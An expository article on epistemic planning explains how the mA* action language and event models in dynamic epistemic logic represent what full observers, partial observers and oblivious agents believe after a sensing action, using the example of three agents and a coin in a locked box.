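# How sensing actions change the beliefs of full observers, partial observers and oblivious agents in epistemic planning

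## The coin in the box, and how beliefs about beliefs are represented

Epistemic planning is the branch of automated planning in which a planner reasons about what agents know and believe as well as about the physical state of the world. *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2017) gives the example of a father who has to fetch a parcel from the post office. If the parcel is a birthday present for his daughter, his plan must also keep her from finding out about it, so part of his goal concerns what she knows.

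A sensing action, such as peeking into a box or checking whether a door is locked, reveals whether some fact holds without changing any fact about the world. An agent alone with the box simply knows more after looking. The effect is harder to describe when other people are in the room. The person who looks is a full observer and learns the fact. A partial observer watches the look and learns that the other person now knows the fact, but does not learn the fact itself. An oblivious agent notices nothing and keeps all their old beliefs, including the now false belief that nobody has looked.

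Logicians study such changes in dynamic epistemic logic, a family of logics in which an action transforms a whole model of who believes what. Planning researchers often describe the actions in mA*, a language of short, English-like statements. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics*, Briglia, Fabiano and Mariani (2025) call mA* the most widely accepted comprehensive action language for epistemic planning with several agents.

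### Three agents and a locked box

The usual example comes from *An Action Language for Multi-Agent Domains*, by Baral, Gelfond and colleagues, which sets out mA*. Three agents, A, B and C, are in a room with a locked box, and A has the key. The box contains a coin, and none of them knows whether it lies heads or tails up. Once the box is open, any agent can find out by peeking in. An agent who is looking at the box while another peeks concludes that the other now knows how the coin lies, but does not learn this itself. Agents can also distract one another, so that the distracted agent stops looking at the box, or signal to one another to start looking. All of this is common knowledge among the three.

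A wants to know whether the coin lies heads or tails up, and she wants B to know that she knows and C to suspect nothing. Her plan is to distract C, signal to B if B is not already looking, open the box, and peek. She has to distract C and signal to B before she peeks, because otherwise C would see her peek and B would miss it.

Researchers still use this small example to test planners, and *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (2024) lists it among the well-known benchmarks. Part of its appeal is that two of A's three goals are about what one agent believes about another. A planner that tracks only the coin, the lock and the key cannot express those goals.

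Baral and colleagues sort the actions in the story into three kinds. A *world-altering* action changes a fluent, which is a basic fact that actions may make true or false. For example, opening the box makes the fluent "the box is open" true. A *sensing* action, such as the peek, refines the performer's beliefs through direct observation. An *announcement* affects the beliefs of those who hear it. For example, A might shout that the coin lies tails up. Baral and colleagues assume that agents announce only truths and that listeners always believe them. They also assume that every action belongs to exactly one kind, which they say is easy to relax.

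In mA*, distracting C is a world-altering action because "C is looking at the box" is a fluent. A plan can therefore change who will notice the next action in the same way that it changes whether the box is open.

### Sensing with only one agent

The idea that looking changes only knowledge goes back at least to Moore's *Reasoning about Knowledge and Action* (1980), which gives looking inside a box as an example of "knowledge-producing actions". Planning systems of the time, such as STRIPS, described an action by listing the facts it requires, removes and adds. The additions could include "the agent knows what is in the box". Moore thought this might work for direct observation but not for tests. Someone who dips litmus paper into a solution sees a colour and infers from what she knows about litmus that the solution is acid. Listing "she knows whether the solution is acid" as an addition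 leaves out that inference.

Moore's alternative used possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. After an ordinary action, the worlds compatible with what the agent knows are the results of doing that action in the worlds compatible with what she knew before. If the action also reveals whether P holds, only the resulting worlds where P has its actual truth value remain. Scherl and Levesque (1993), in *The Frame Problem And Knowledge-Producing Actions*, adapted this to the situation calculus, a logical language for describing how actions lead from one situation to the next. They proved that knowledge-producing actions affect no fluent except the one that records what the agent knows.

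Son and Baral (2001), in *Formalizing sensing actions*, who credit Moore with the first formal treatment, have the most compact version. They describe a situation by a pair ⟨s, Σ⟩, where s is the real state of the world and Σ is the set of states the agent thinks it may be in. When the agent senses a fluent f,

⟨s, Σ⟩ becomes ⟨s, {s′ ∈ Σ : s′ and s agree on f}⟩.

The real state s is the same before and after the sensing action. If the coin lies tails up and A does not know it, the pair is ⟨tails, {tails, heads}⟩ before she peeks and ⟨tails, {tails}⟩ afterwards.

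Giving each of the three agents a set of this kind is not enough to represent their beliefs. After A's peek, B and C both still think that the coin may lie either way, so each has the set {tails, heads}. But B has learned something important about A, while C has learned nothing, and a set of ways the coin might lie cannot represent that difference.

### Worlds and links

A Kripke model can represent beliefs about beliefs. It consists of a set of possible worlds, a record of which fluents are true in each world, and an accessibility relation for each agent. An accessibility relation is a set of links, where a link for agent i from world w to world v means that in w, agent i considers v possible. One of the worlds is the actual one. In symbols, a model is M = ⟨S, π, R_1, …, R_n⟩, where S is the set of worlds, π specifies which fluents are true in each world, and R_i is agent i's accessibility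 relation.

Formulas about belief start from fluents, which combine with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨) in the usual way. For each agent i there is also an operator Bel_i, so that Bel_A tail means that A believes the coin lies tails up. (Most papers write B_i, which is awkward when one of the agents is B.) The operator can stand in front of any formula, including one that already contains it, and this is how beliefs about beliefs come in. Its truth condition is

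(M, w) ⊨ Bel_i φ exactly when (M, v) ⊨ φ for every v with (w, v) ∈ R_i.

An agent believes φ when φ is true in every world the agent considers possible. If φ is true in some of those worlds and false in others, the agent believes neither φ nor its negation.

At the start of the story the model needs only two worlds. The full example has eight fluents (how the coin lies, whether the box is open, and for each agent whether that agent has a key and is looking), which would allow 256 combinations. But if everyone can see the box, the key and one another, the agents are unsure only about the coin. Call the worlds t, where the coin lies tails up, and h, where it lies heads up, and let t be the actual one. (Baral and colleagues make it heads in their drawing, but the choice makes no difference here.) Each of the three agents has links from each world to itself and to the other. The actual world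 is marked only for the modeller, since none of the agents can tell which world they are in.

Bel_A tail is false at t. A's links from t lead to t and to h, and "tail" is false at h, so A does not believe that the coin lies tails up.

The next formula is about whether she has any view on the matter at all:

Bel_A tail ∨ Bel_A ¬tail.

This disjunction is the standard way to express that A knows *whether* the coin lies tails up, rather than *that* it does. We can write it as Kw_A tail. *Epistemic Logic and Information Update* (Baltag, van Ditmarsch and Moss, 2009) defines it this way for knowledge. The same form works for belief, though an agent can then "know whether" and be wrong. We have just seen that the left disjunct is false at t. The right disjunct is also false there, because A considers t possible and "tail" is true at t. So Kw_A tail is false at t.

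The nested formula Bel_B ¬Kw_A tail means that B believes A does not know whether the coin lies tails up. To evaluate it at t, we follow B's links from t and then A's links from each world we reach. B's links lead to t and h, so ¬Kw_A tail must hold at both. We have just seen that it holds at t. It also holds at h, because A's links from h lead to both worlds too. The nested formula is therefore true at t.

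We can now write down A's goals. She wants Kw_A tail and Bel_B Kw_A tail to become true, and Bel_C ¬Kw_A tail to stay true. The goal for B uses "whether" because Bel_B Bel_A tail would require B to believe that A takes the coin to lie tails up, and if B trusts A's observation, B would then know how the coin lies too. The weaker goal leaves B uncertain how the coin lies. If we delete only A's links between t and h in the two-world model, A believes "tail" at t and "not tail" at h, so she knows whether the coin lies tails up at both worlds. B still considers both worlds possible, and therefore believes that A knows without knowing what she knows. The difference between B and C that the sets of coin positions could not capture lies in the links that A has at the worlds B considers possible.

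Beliefs can nest to any depth, and common belief is the limiting case. If E φ means "everyone in the group believes φ", then φ is common belief in the group when E φ, E E φ, E E E φ and so on are all true. To establish this, it is enough to check that φ holds at every world reachable from the actual world by a chain of one or more links, where each link may belong to any member of the group. In the two-world model, every chain ends at t or h, and no agent knows how the coin lies at either world, so it is common belief that nobody knows.

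### Belief that need not be true

In everyday language we would say "knows" at many of these points, and much of the literature uses "knows" and "believes" interchangeably. The distinction matters for C. Let p stand for "nobody knows how the coin lies". At the beginning all three agents believe p, and it is true. After A carries out her plan, p is false, and both A and B are aware of that, but C noticed nothing and still believes p. If the operator stood for knowledge, C would know something false. Baral and colleagues therefore work with belief, and they borrow the reading "to the best of my information" from the logician Johan van Benthem.

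A small model can represent C's mistake. It leaves out B, keeps t and h with their links for A and C, and adds a third world, t*, as the actual one. In t* the coin lies tails up and A has looked, so her only link from t* leads back to t*. C's links from t* lead only to t and h. Bel_A tail is true at t*, so p is false there. But p is true at both t and h, the worlds C considers possible, so Bel_C p is true at t*.

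The same fluents are true in t and t*, and only the links differ. A possible world in this sense is therefore more than a list of facts, a distinction that Baltag and colleagues emphasize. This makes computation harder. Briglia and colleagues note that the number of combinations of facts is finite, but a model may contain many copies of the same combination, and models can grow without bound as plans get longer.

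False belief also affects how common belief should be defined. Baral and colleagues start the sequence with φ itself rather than E φ, so anything a group commonly believes is true by definition. This makes no difference for knowledge, which is always true. But in t*, where p is false, C believes p, believes that C believes p, and so on forever, yet p is oddly not a common belief of the group whose only member is C. Starting at E φ avoids this.

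Logicians sort notions of knowledge and belief by the conditions they satisfy, and each condition corresponds to a property of the links.

| Condition | In plain words | Property of the links | S5 | KD45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | An agent who believes φ, and believes that φ implies ψ, also believes ψ | None; it holds in every Kripke model | Yes | Yes |
| T | Whatever an agent believes is true | Reflexive: every world has a link to itself | Yes | No |
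| D | An agent never believes a contradiction | Serial: every world has at least one link out of it | Yes (it follows from T) | Yes |
| 4 | An agent who believes φ believes that she believes it | Transitive: if w has a link to v and v has one to u, then w has one to u | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | An agent who does not believe φ believes that she does not | Euclidean: if w has links to v and to u, then v has a link to u | Yes | Yes |

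The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) calls S5 the common "logic of knowledge" and KD45 the common "logic of belief". S5 differs from KD45 only by adding T. In an S5 model, links always run both ways: if w has a link to v, T gives w a link to itself, and the Euclidean property then gives a link from v back to w. C's links from t* to t and h run only one way; they satisfy D, 4 and 5 but fail T. The two-world model at the start of the story is S5 for everyone, so the unnoticed peek takes C out of S5. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* makes the same observation about private announcements, where those left out do not even consider it possible that anyone has learned anything.

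K, 4 and 5 are idealisations. Real people do not draw every conclusion open to them, and they often do not know what they fail to know. Baltag and colleagues compare the idealised agent to the frictionless plane in physics. They advise assuming that an opponent has worked out everything that can be worked out, but not assuming this of yourself or your allies. In A's plan, C is the opponent and B is the ally. A can safely assume that C will draw every possible conclusion from what C sees. Assuming the same of B is riskier, because the plan succeeds only if B sees her peek and concludes that she now knows.

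D can also fail. Burigana, Felli and colleagues (2023), in *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)*, point out that the standard method of computing beliefs after an action does not always preserve D. An agent who is certain that the coin lies heads up, then looks and sees tails, can end with no links. By the truth condition for Bel, such an agent believes every formula, including contradictions.

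## Stating what the action reveals and who observes it

In mA*, a complete description of peeking at the coin takes four lines. Baral and colleagues write them as follows:

```
executable peek⟨x⟩ if opened, looking(x)
peek⟨x⟩ determines tail
x observes peek⟨x⟩
y aware of peek⟨x⟩ if looking(y)
```

Here x and y stand for any two different agents, so the same four lines cover a peek by A, B or C. The angle brackets contain the agent who performs the action, or a group of agents, as in peek⟨{A, B}⟩, where A and B look into the box together.

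The "executable" line gives the precondition. An agent can peek only if the box is open and the agent is looking at it. Preconditions may also mention beliefs. For example, an agent can shout that the coin is tails up only if that is true and the agent believes it.

The "determines" line names the fluent whose truth value the action reveals. It does not give the value, because someone who peeks cannot choose what she will see, so the line is the same whether the coin lies heads or tails up. This fluent corresponds to f in Son and Baral's single-agent definition. Only a fluent can appear here, so no sensing action in mA* directly reveals what another agent believes. Baral and colleagues also assume that agents never observe anything false. Announcements use a separate line, such as "shout_tail⟨x⟩ announces tail", which does give the content, because the speaker chooses what to tell the others.

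The "observes" line unconditionally makes x a full observer of x's own peek. This must be stated because mA* has no built-in rule that agents notice their own actions. Baral, Gelfond and colleagues (2012), in *An Action Language for Reasoning about Beliefs in Multi-Agent Domains*, which presents the earlier language mA+, point out that an agent may perform an action without observing its effects.

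The "aware of" line makes any other agent a partial observer, provided that agent is looking at the box.

No line declares an agent oblivious. An agent is oblivious by default if the description has no "observes" or "aware of" line for that agent, or if the condition in the line is false. In *Answer Set Programming and Planning with Knowledge and World-Altering Actions*, Pontelli, Son and colleagues translated a related language, mA0, into a logic program and made this default an explicit rule, under which an agent is oblivious of an action if the program cannot derive that the agent observes it fully or partially. The default fits a general assumption behind mA* that agents keep their beliefs unless something changes them.

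The default keeps descriptions short, but an omission can leave an agent with false beliefs. If we left out the "observes" line, A would peek into the box and still believe that nobody had peeked.

### What each class knows

The three classes differ in what an agent knows about the action, about its result and about the other agents.

| Class | Knows that the action happens | Learns the result | Knows which class everyone is in |
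|---|---|---|---|
| Full observer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Partial observer | Yes | No, only that the full observers learn it | Yes |
| Oblivious agent | No, and believes that nothing happened | No | No |

The last column is easy to overlook because none of the four lines mentions it. Suppose A peeks while B watches and C looks away. B then knows that C noticed nothing, A knows that B knows this, and so on. Baral, Gelfond and colleagues make the same assumption for mAL, another relative of mA*, in *Reasoning About the Beliefs of Agents in Multi-Agent Domains*. This assumption is strong, since real onlookers are often unsure who else is watching.

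An agent who sees an action without understanding it can also count as oblivious. In one of Baral and colleagues' examples, A and B have agreed that A will raise her hand if the coin lies heads up, but C does not know what the gesture means. The description has no line for C, so C counts as oblivious, even though C might well see the hand go up. Seeing the signal without understanding it has the same effect on the beliefs in the example as not seeing it.

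An agent who watches a sensing action may be a full or a partial observer. In *On Representing Actions in Multi-Agent Domains*, Baral and Gelfond give a version of the box story in which an agent who is looking from nearby observes the peek fully, while one who is looking from further away observes it only partially. In the usual version, nobody can see into the box without peeking, so every onlooker is a partial observer. The modeller has to decide which version fits the situation.

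### Why opening the box has no partial observers

In mA*, sensing actions and announcements can have full observers, partial observers and oblivious agents, but world-altering actions, such as opening the box, can have only full observers and oblivious agents.

When A peeks, B can see her do it without seeing the coin. With an announcement, B may notice that someone is telling A something about the coin but not hear what it is. Opening the box has no hidden result for a partial observer to miss, because world-altering actions in mA* are deterministic. Anyone who sees A open the box and knows what opening does can conclude that the box is open.

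This reasoning does not cover every world-altering action, and in the mA+ paper Baral and colleagues call the restriction a simplification. They also give an example that it does not fit well, in which someone may know that a shot was fired but not whether the bullet hit its target.

We can get part of the way with a conditional effect, which mA* permits:

shoot⟨x⟩ causes hit if aimed_well

Any observer who does not know whether x aimed well will then not know whether the bullet hit, even someone standing right beside the target. This is because a world-altering action changes facts, but observers learn nothing new from it about which facts were true, except that its precondition held. To let the person beside the target find out, the modeller has to add a separate sensing action, such as inspecting the target. That person can then be a full observer of the inspection, while those further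 away are partial observers. The result is accurate, but it splits what looks like one event into two.

### The frame of reference

Two of the four lines for peeking have conditions that depend on the state, so an agent's class can differ from one peek to the next. Baral and colleagues call the resulting division of the agents the frame of reference. Let D be the set of all statements in the description, and let AG be the set of all agents. For an action a in a model M with actual world w, the frame of reference is the triple (F, P, O), where

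F = {i : D contains "i observes a if φ" and (M, w) ⊨ φ}

P = {i : D contains "i aware of a if φ" and (M, w) ⊨ φ}

O = AG \ (F ∪ P).

F contains the full observers, P the partial observers, and O everyone else. Each agent must belong to only one of these sets, so Baral and colleagues require that the conditions that make an agent a full observer and those that make the same agent a partial observer can never both be true.

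The conditions φ are evaluated at the actual world, so B's role as an observer depends on whether B really is looking at the box, whatever A or C may believe about it. In mA* the conditions can only mention fluents, but mAL also allows them to mention beliefs, so a modeller could make B notice the peek only if B already suspects A of something.

To find a frame, we need to know the initial situation, which is described by statements that begin with "initially". In the coin example, these statements make the initial situation common belief, including that all three agents are looking at the box. Baral and colleagues pay particular attention to initial statements that give plain facts, or common beliefs that a given agent believes a fact, knows whether it holds, or does not know whether it holds. If the statements settle enough of these questions and the starting model is S5, only finitely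 many starting models are possible, counting models that satisfy the same formulas as one, so a planner can compute them all.

Suppose A opens the box while everyone is looking and then peeks. The only "observes" line for her peek is the one for A, so F = {A}. B and C are both looking, so the "aware of" line applies to them and P = {B, C}. No agent is oblivious, so the frame is ({A}, {B, C}, ∅). C finds out that A knows how the coin lies, which A wanted to avoid.

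### Distracting and signalling

A can change the frame before she peeks. The actions for doing so are ordinary world-altering actions:

```
executable distract(y)⟨x⟩ if looking(x), looking(y)
distract(y)⟨x⟩ causes ¬looking(y)
executable signal(y)⟨x⟩ if looking(x), ¬looking(y)
signal(y)⟨x⟩ causes looking(y)
```

Neither action refers to peeking. They only change the fluent "looking", which the "aware of" line for peeking uses as its condition. If A distracts C, "looking(C)" becomes false, the condition fails, and C moves from P to O. If A then signals to C, C moves back again. The four lines for peeking stay the same throughout, and so does A's action:

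| What A does after opening the box | Who is still looking | Frame of reference for A's peek |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A, B and C | ({A}, {B, C}, ∅) |
| Distracts C | A and B | ({A}, {B}, {C}) |
| Distracts B and C | A | ({A}, ∅, {B, C}) |

The middle row is the one A wants. B sees her peek and C does not.

In this version A opens the box before she distracts C, whereas in the original story's plan she distracts C first. Both orders achieve her goals, since she only needs to hide the peek. They differ in what C believes about the box, because if C is already looking away when A opens it, C goes on believing that it is closed.

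The preconditions restrict the order of the steps in another way. A distracted agent is no longer looking, so it cannot distract anyone else. When Pontelli and colleagues had a solver search for ways to keep both B and C unaware, some of the plans it found began with B distracting C, after which A distracted B. The mA* preconditions do not allow these two steps in the reverse order.

Baral and colleagues overlook a precondition of the signal action in their worked example. Under their own "executable" line, A can only signal to someone who is not looking at the box. Everyone is looking at it when the example starts, yet A's plan includes signaling to B. The plan works if she skips that step.

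A more important detail concerns who notices a distraction. In the mA* description, the agent who distracts and the agent who gets distracted both observe the action, but there is no line for anyone else. By default, then, B is oblivious when A distracts C, and B continues to believe that C is looking at the box. That makes B mistaken about who will notice the peek, which is a harder case than the one we want here. The mAL paper avoids it with an additional line. In the notation used above, it reads:

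z observes distract(y)⟨x⟩ if looking(z)

We assume this line and a matching one for signalling. Any attentive agent then sees the distraction, and when A peeks, B knows that C has looked away.

### Observability in the state or in the action

Logicians and planning researchers have represented the facts about who is watching in different places. In mA*, they are fluents in the state. In dynamic epistemic logic, they are usually part of the action, which is represented as an event model, a graph of the events that may be taking place, with links showing which of them each agent can tell apart. A peek that only B watches and a peek that B and C both watch are therefore different actions with different graphs.

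The three classes grew out of work on these graphs. The logicians Alexandru Baltag and Lawrence Moss had used them to model peeks that everyone else watches and peeks that no one else notices. In 2011 Baral and Gelfond combined the two cases, with A peeking, B watching and C oblivious. They also noted that an agent's role often depends on the state of the world, and proposed using "observes" and "partially observes" statements to work out the right graph.

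An early version of the language, mA, fixed each agent's role in advance. The 2012 paper on mA+ let the roles change with the state. Its main example is a prison escape in which A has to take a key while the guard B is distracted and the accomplice C is watching. In 2013 mAL added constraints between fluents, so that, for instance, a briefcase becomes unlocked as soon as both latches are open. Gelfond's doctoral dissertation, *Representing and Reasoning about Dynamic Multi-Agent Domains* (2018), is devoted to this approach. The 2022 article on mA* by Baral and colleagues in *Artificial Intelligence* kept the three classes. mA* also records who performs an action, which mA+ had left out of its formal definitions, and corrects a full observer's false belief about the fact sensed.

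Baral and colleagues give several reasons for putting observability in the state. One is that the same action can then occur twice with different onlookers. In one of their examples, A peeks while B is looking and C is not, then signals to C, and then peeks again. In mA* this is simply

peek⟨A⟩; signal(C)⟨A⟩; peek⟨A⟩.

The signal changes the frame from ({A}, {B}, {C}) for the first peek to ({A}, {B, C}, ∅) for the second. With event models, the modeller has to supply a separate graph for each peek, and nothing in the graphs connects the second one to the signal. Each graph also repeats information about who is looking that the state may already contain.

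They also argue that an agent can carry out only an action in the mA* sense. A can peek into a box, but it is much less clear what it would mean for her to carry out a graph that includes B's and C's perspectives on what she is doing. The fluent "looking(B)" doesn't raise this problem, because a fluent only has to be true and nobody has to execute it.

Their remaining argument is about search. A description in mA* has a finite number of actions, so there are finitely many plans of a given length, but there are infinitely many possible event models even with few fluents.

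This last argument is weaker than it looks, because a planner that works with event models does not have to search through all possible graphs. The modeller can give it a finite list, with one version of the peek whose precondition is that B is looking and C is not, another for when both are looking, and so on. The planner could then also produce a plan in which A distracts C first, which makes the right version of the peek available. However, the list grows exponentially with the number of agents.

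The stronger argument for mA* is therefore that it saves the modeller work. If a fourth agent walked into the room, we would have to add to the initial statements whether the newcomer is looking and what the newcomer knows, but the four lines for peeking would already apply, since x and y stand for any agents. With a list of event models, we would have to redraw every graph and add new ones. Baral and colleagues had already objected in the mA+ paper that descriptions based on event models are not "elaboration tolerant", meaning that a small change to the story forces a large change to the description.

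The tradeoff is that mA* is less expressive than event models, as Baral and colleagues concede. A frame of reference puts each agent in exactly one class, and everyone who notices the action agrees about who is in which. Suppose A peeks into the box, believing that B is looking with her, when B has noticed nothing. An event model can represent this directly, but no set of mA* statements can, because B would have to be oblivious in reality and a full observer in A's mind. Baral and colleagues suggest that additional fluents about who is watching whom could store such beliefs in the state, but they have no theory of how actions would change those fluents and leave the extension for later work.

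## Building the event model of a sensing action

When C fails to notice A's peek, we need the extra world t* to represent C's mistake. So far we have added it by hand, but even small models of this kind are hard to get right that way. Baltag and colleagues use a three-world model for a story in which Bao secretly learns how a coin lies while Amina suspects nothing, and they encourage readers to try drawing it to see how difficult it is.

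Larger stories are much harder to model world by world. In *The Logic of Public Announcements, Common Knowledge, and Private Suspicions*, Baltag, Moss and Solecki (1999) describe three children, A, B and C, who can each see whether the others are dirty but not whether they are dirty themselves. All three know that at least one of them is dirty, which leaves seven possible worlds. C then falls asleep for a minute, and A and B tell each other that they don't know whether they are dirty. The model now needs twelve worlds, five in which the conversation took place and the original seven, which have to stay because C still believes what she believed before she fell asleep. If C was only pretending to sleep and thinks she may have heard whispering, the model has 24 worlds, and Baltag, Moss and Solecki no longer justify each world individually.

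They solved this by modelling the event separately from the world. An agent can be unsure what is happening much as she can be unsure how a coin lies, so they represented both kinds of uncertainty with the same kind of graph. An event model has possible events where a Kripke model has possible worlds. A fixed calculation, the product update, then combines the two graphs into a model of what everyone believes after the event.

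### Events, links and preconditions

An event model is U = ⟨Ev, Q_1, …, Q_n, pre, sub⟩, where Ev is the set of events and Q_i is the set of links for agent i. A link from event e to event e′ means that if e happens, agent i considers it possible that e′ happened. (Most papers use R_i both for these links and for the ones between worlds.) The precondition pre(e) is a formula that must be true in a world for e to happen there, and sub(e) lists the changes that e makes to fluents. The modeller also marks one or more events as designated, meaning that any of them may be the one actually taking place.

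An agent learns from an event because the event has a precondition. For example, the event of seeing tails can happen only if the coin lies tails up. An agent who is certain that this event happened can therefore rule out every world where the coin lies heads up.

The original event models had no sub because they covered only changes in belief. The computer scientist Jan van Eijck added it later so that events could change facts too. For sensing actions, sub is always empty, so every fluent keeps its value.

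### Anne, Bill and the coin under the cup

*Semantic results for ontic and epistemic change* (van Ditmarsch and Kooi, 2018) gives one of the simplest examples. Anne shakes a coin in a cup and puts the cup upside down on the table. The coin has landed heads up, but neither she nor Bill knows this. Anne then lifts the cup and looks at the coin, while Bill watches her but cannot see the coin himself.

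The event model for this has two events, "Anne sees heads" and "Anne sees tails". The precondition of each is that the coin lies that way up. Anne has a link from each event only to itself, since she can tell what she is seeing. Bill has links from each event to both events, so he considers both possible. He doesn't consider it possible that she never looked, because the model has no event in which she doesn't look. Anne's links also represent what she believes about Bill. Her only link from "Anne sees heads" leads back to that event, where Bill has his two links, so she knows that he saw her look and that he couldn't see the coin.

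Now suppose that Bill doesn't notice. The events are "Anne sees heads" and an event that van Ditmarsch and Kooi call "skip", in which nothing happens except that time passes. The precondition of skip is ⊤, which is true in every world. Anne still has a link from "Anne sees heads" to itself, but Bill's only link from there leads to skip, so he doesn't consider the real event possible. Both have a link from skip to itself. The model needs no event for seeing tails, because Anne knows that she saw heads and Bill thinks that she saw nothing.

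Bill's link to skip runs only one way, like C's links from t* to t and h. In *Logics for Epistemic Actions*, Baltag, Moss and Solecki (2023) point out that a textbook by van Ditmarsch, van der Hoek and Kooi allows only links that run both ways. An agent in the textbook's models can therefore never rule out the event that is really happening, so those models cannot represent cheating, whereas the models of Baltag, Moss and Solecki can.

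An event model can also combine sensing with changing facts. In another version of the example, Anne uses sleight of hand to make the coin land tails, and Bill, who sees her lift the cup, considers this possible. Van Ditmarsch and Kooi add a third event, with the precondition ⊤, that sets the coin to tails. Bill cannot distinguish it from the two events in which Anne only looks. In mA* this would take at least two actions, because no single mA* action can both reveal a fact and change one.

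### From the concealed coin to cheating and lying

Alexandru Baltag and Lawrence Moss explained event models with a longer series of stories about a coin in a closed box, which Baral and Gelfond retell. The series begins with the coin concealed, so that neither A nor B knows that it lies heads up. What happens next varies:

| What happens | Events | A's links | B's links |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public announcement that the coin lies heads up | "The coin lies heads up" | From the event to itself | From the event to itself |
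| A semi-private viewing, in which A looks while B watches | "A sees heads" and "A sees tails" | From each event to itself | From each event to both |
| Cheating, in which A looks and B notices nothing | "A sees heads" and "nothing happens" | From each event to itself | From both events to "nothing happens" |

The graphs for the semi-private viewing and the cheating are the ones we have just seen for Anne and Bill.

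Baral and Gelfond suggest reading the cheating model as one where A learns that the coin lies heads up, while B thinks that A has learned ⊤, which is always true and so tells her nothing. Replacing ⊤ with another formula lets the agents disagree about what A learned, not only about whether she learned anything. If A learns φ and B believes that she learned ψ, the real event has precondition φ, and B's link leads to an event with precondition ψ.

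Lying works in a similar way. A has not looked into the box, but she convinces B that she knows the coin is heads up. The real event's precondition is that A does not know this. B's only link leads to a different event, whose precondition is that the coin is heads up and A knows it.

This is not enough for the lie to work. At the start B is certain A hasn't looked, so the precondition of the event B thinks is happening is false in every world B considers possible. B would end up with no links and, as we saw earlier, would believe everything, including contradictions. Baral and Gelfond therefore use two event models in a row. The first makes B suspect A may have looked, and the second is the lie.

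### Three events for three classes of observer

The mA* construction puts the semi-private viewing and the cheating into a single graph. Suppose that a sensing action has precondition ψ and reveals the fluent f, and that its frame of reference is (F, P, O). The event model that Baral and colleagues define for it has three events:

| Event | What happens | Precondition | Changes to fluents |
|---|---|---|---|
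| σ | The action takes place and f turns out to be true | ψ ∧ f | None |
| τ | The action takes place and f turns out to be false | ψ ∧ ¬f | None |
| ε | Nothing happens | ⊤ | None |

The links for agent i depend only on i's class:

Q_i = {(σ, σ), (τ, τ), (ε, ε)} if i is in F

Q_i = {(σ, σ), (τ, τ), (ε, ε), (σ, τ), (τ, σ)} if i is in P

Q_i = {(σ, ε), (τ, ε), (ε, ε)} if i is in O.

When A peeks while B watches and C is distracted, the frame is ({A}, {B}, {C}). Here f is "tail", and ψ is the condition that the box is open and A is looking at it. So the precondition of σ is opened ∧ looking(A) ∧ tail, and the precondition of τ is opened ∧ looking(A) ∧ ¬tail. In our story the coin lies tails up, so σ is the actual event.

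A is a full observer, so her only link from σ leads back to σ. When σ happens, she is certain that she looked and saw tails. If the coin had been heads up, τ would have happened instead, and her only link from τ leads back to τ.

B is a partial observer and has two links from σ. The link to τ means that B thinks A may have seen heads, and the link back to σ means that B thinks A may have seen tails, which is what happened. Without the link back to σ, B would wrongly conclude that the coin lies heads up. B has no link from σ or τ to ε, so B is certain that A looked.

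C is oblivious, so C's only link from each of σ and τ leads to ε. C therefore believes that nothing happened, whatever A sees.

All three agents also have a link from ε to itself. A and B don't consider ε possible when A peeks, so their links from ε describe what *C* thinks they believe. C's link from σ leads to ε, and A's and B's links from ε lead back to ε. So C wrongly believes that A and B believe nothing happened.

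We can check the assumption that everyone who notices the action knows who is in which class by following links in the same way. B's links from σ lead to σ and τ, and C's only link from each of these leads to ε, so B believes that C noticed nothing. A's link from σ leads back to σ, where B has links to σ and τ, so A believes that B saw her look without learning what she saw. The same pattern holds at τ, and A's and B's links from σ and τ lead only to these two events. Who is in which class is therefore common belief between A and B.

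The precondition of ε has to be ⊤ because C must not learn anything. If it were "the box is open", C would be certain that an event possible only with the box open had happened, and would come to believe that the box was open just because A had secretly peeked. A and B, however, can conclude that the box was open when A peeked, because every event they consider possible has ψ in its precondition.

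World-altering actions have no partial observers, so their event models don't need τ. When A opens the box, σ makes "the box is open" true and ε changes nothing. The model links each event to itself for full observers, and links both events to ε for oblivious agents.

### When a class is empty

If one of the classes has no members, part of the graph becomes irrelevant. Suppose A peeks while B and C are both distracted, so there are no partial observers. A's only link from σ leads back to σ. B's and C's only links from σ lead to ε, and every link from ε leads back to ε. τ is therefore unreachable from σ, because only partial observers have a link from σ to τ.

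The remaining events, σ and ε, form van Ditmarsch and Kooi's model of Anne looking without Bill noticing, with ε as skip. The only difference is that σ also requires ψ, whereas Anne can lift the cup whenever she likes. The event τ stays in the graph but doesn't affect anyone's beliefs after σ, because beliefs depend only on what an agent's links can reach.

Other frames give other parts of the same graph:

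| Frame of reference | Events we can reach from σ | Matching story |
|---|---|---|
| ({A}, {B}, {C}) | σ, τ and ε | A looks, B watches and C is distracted |
| ({A}, {B, C}, ∅) | σ and τ | The semi-private viewing |
| ({A}, ∅, {B, C}) | σ and ε | Cheating |
| ({A, B, C}, ∅, ∅) | σ | The public announcement |

In the last row all three agents look into the box together, and the remaining graph is the same as for a public announcement that the coin lies tails up. Baltag and colleagues compare these two cases in their own coin story, where Amina and Bao end up with the same beliefs about the coin whether they open the box together or someone outside shouts how the coin lies. They conclude that models of this kind cannot distinguish between sources of information.

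Baral and Gelfond had already drawn the three-event graph for one watched and one unnoticed peek, without the precondition ψ. At the time, they knew of no work that explained what each event and link contributes, so that a modeller could build a graph from its parts. They suggested looking for a general algorithm. The mA* definition is such an algorithm for actions with these three classes of agents.

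This construction does not cover every kind of sensing. Baral and Gelfond also describe a sensor that may not work. A tries to use it to find out how the coin lies, B watches without learning the outcome, and C is oblivious. The model needs four events because the sensor may show heads, show tails or fail, and C believes that nothing happened. The failure and "nothing happens" both have the precondition ⊤, and A learns nothing about the coin from either. But their links differ, so B considers it possible that A has learned how the coin lies if the sensor fails, but not if nothing happens. Two events can therefore differ even if they have the same precondition, just as t and t* are different worlds with the same facts.

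To keep the definition short, Baral and colleagues also assume that each action reveals only one fluent. If a peek revealed both how the coin lies and whether it is gold, it would have four possible results, and the graph would need an event for each, as well as ε.

### Why sensing has two designated events and announcing has one

For a sensing action, both σ and τ are designated events, because a planner must predict the effects of a peek before anyone has looked and so must allow for either result. Baltag and colleagues describe each designated event as a possible "deterministic resolution" of an action whose outcome is open.

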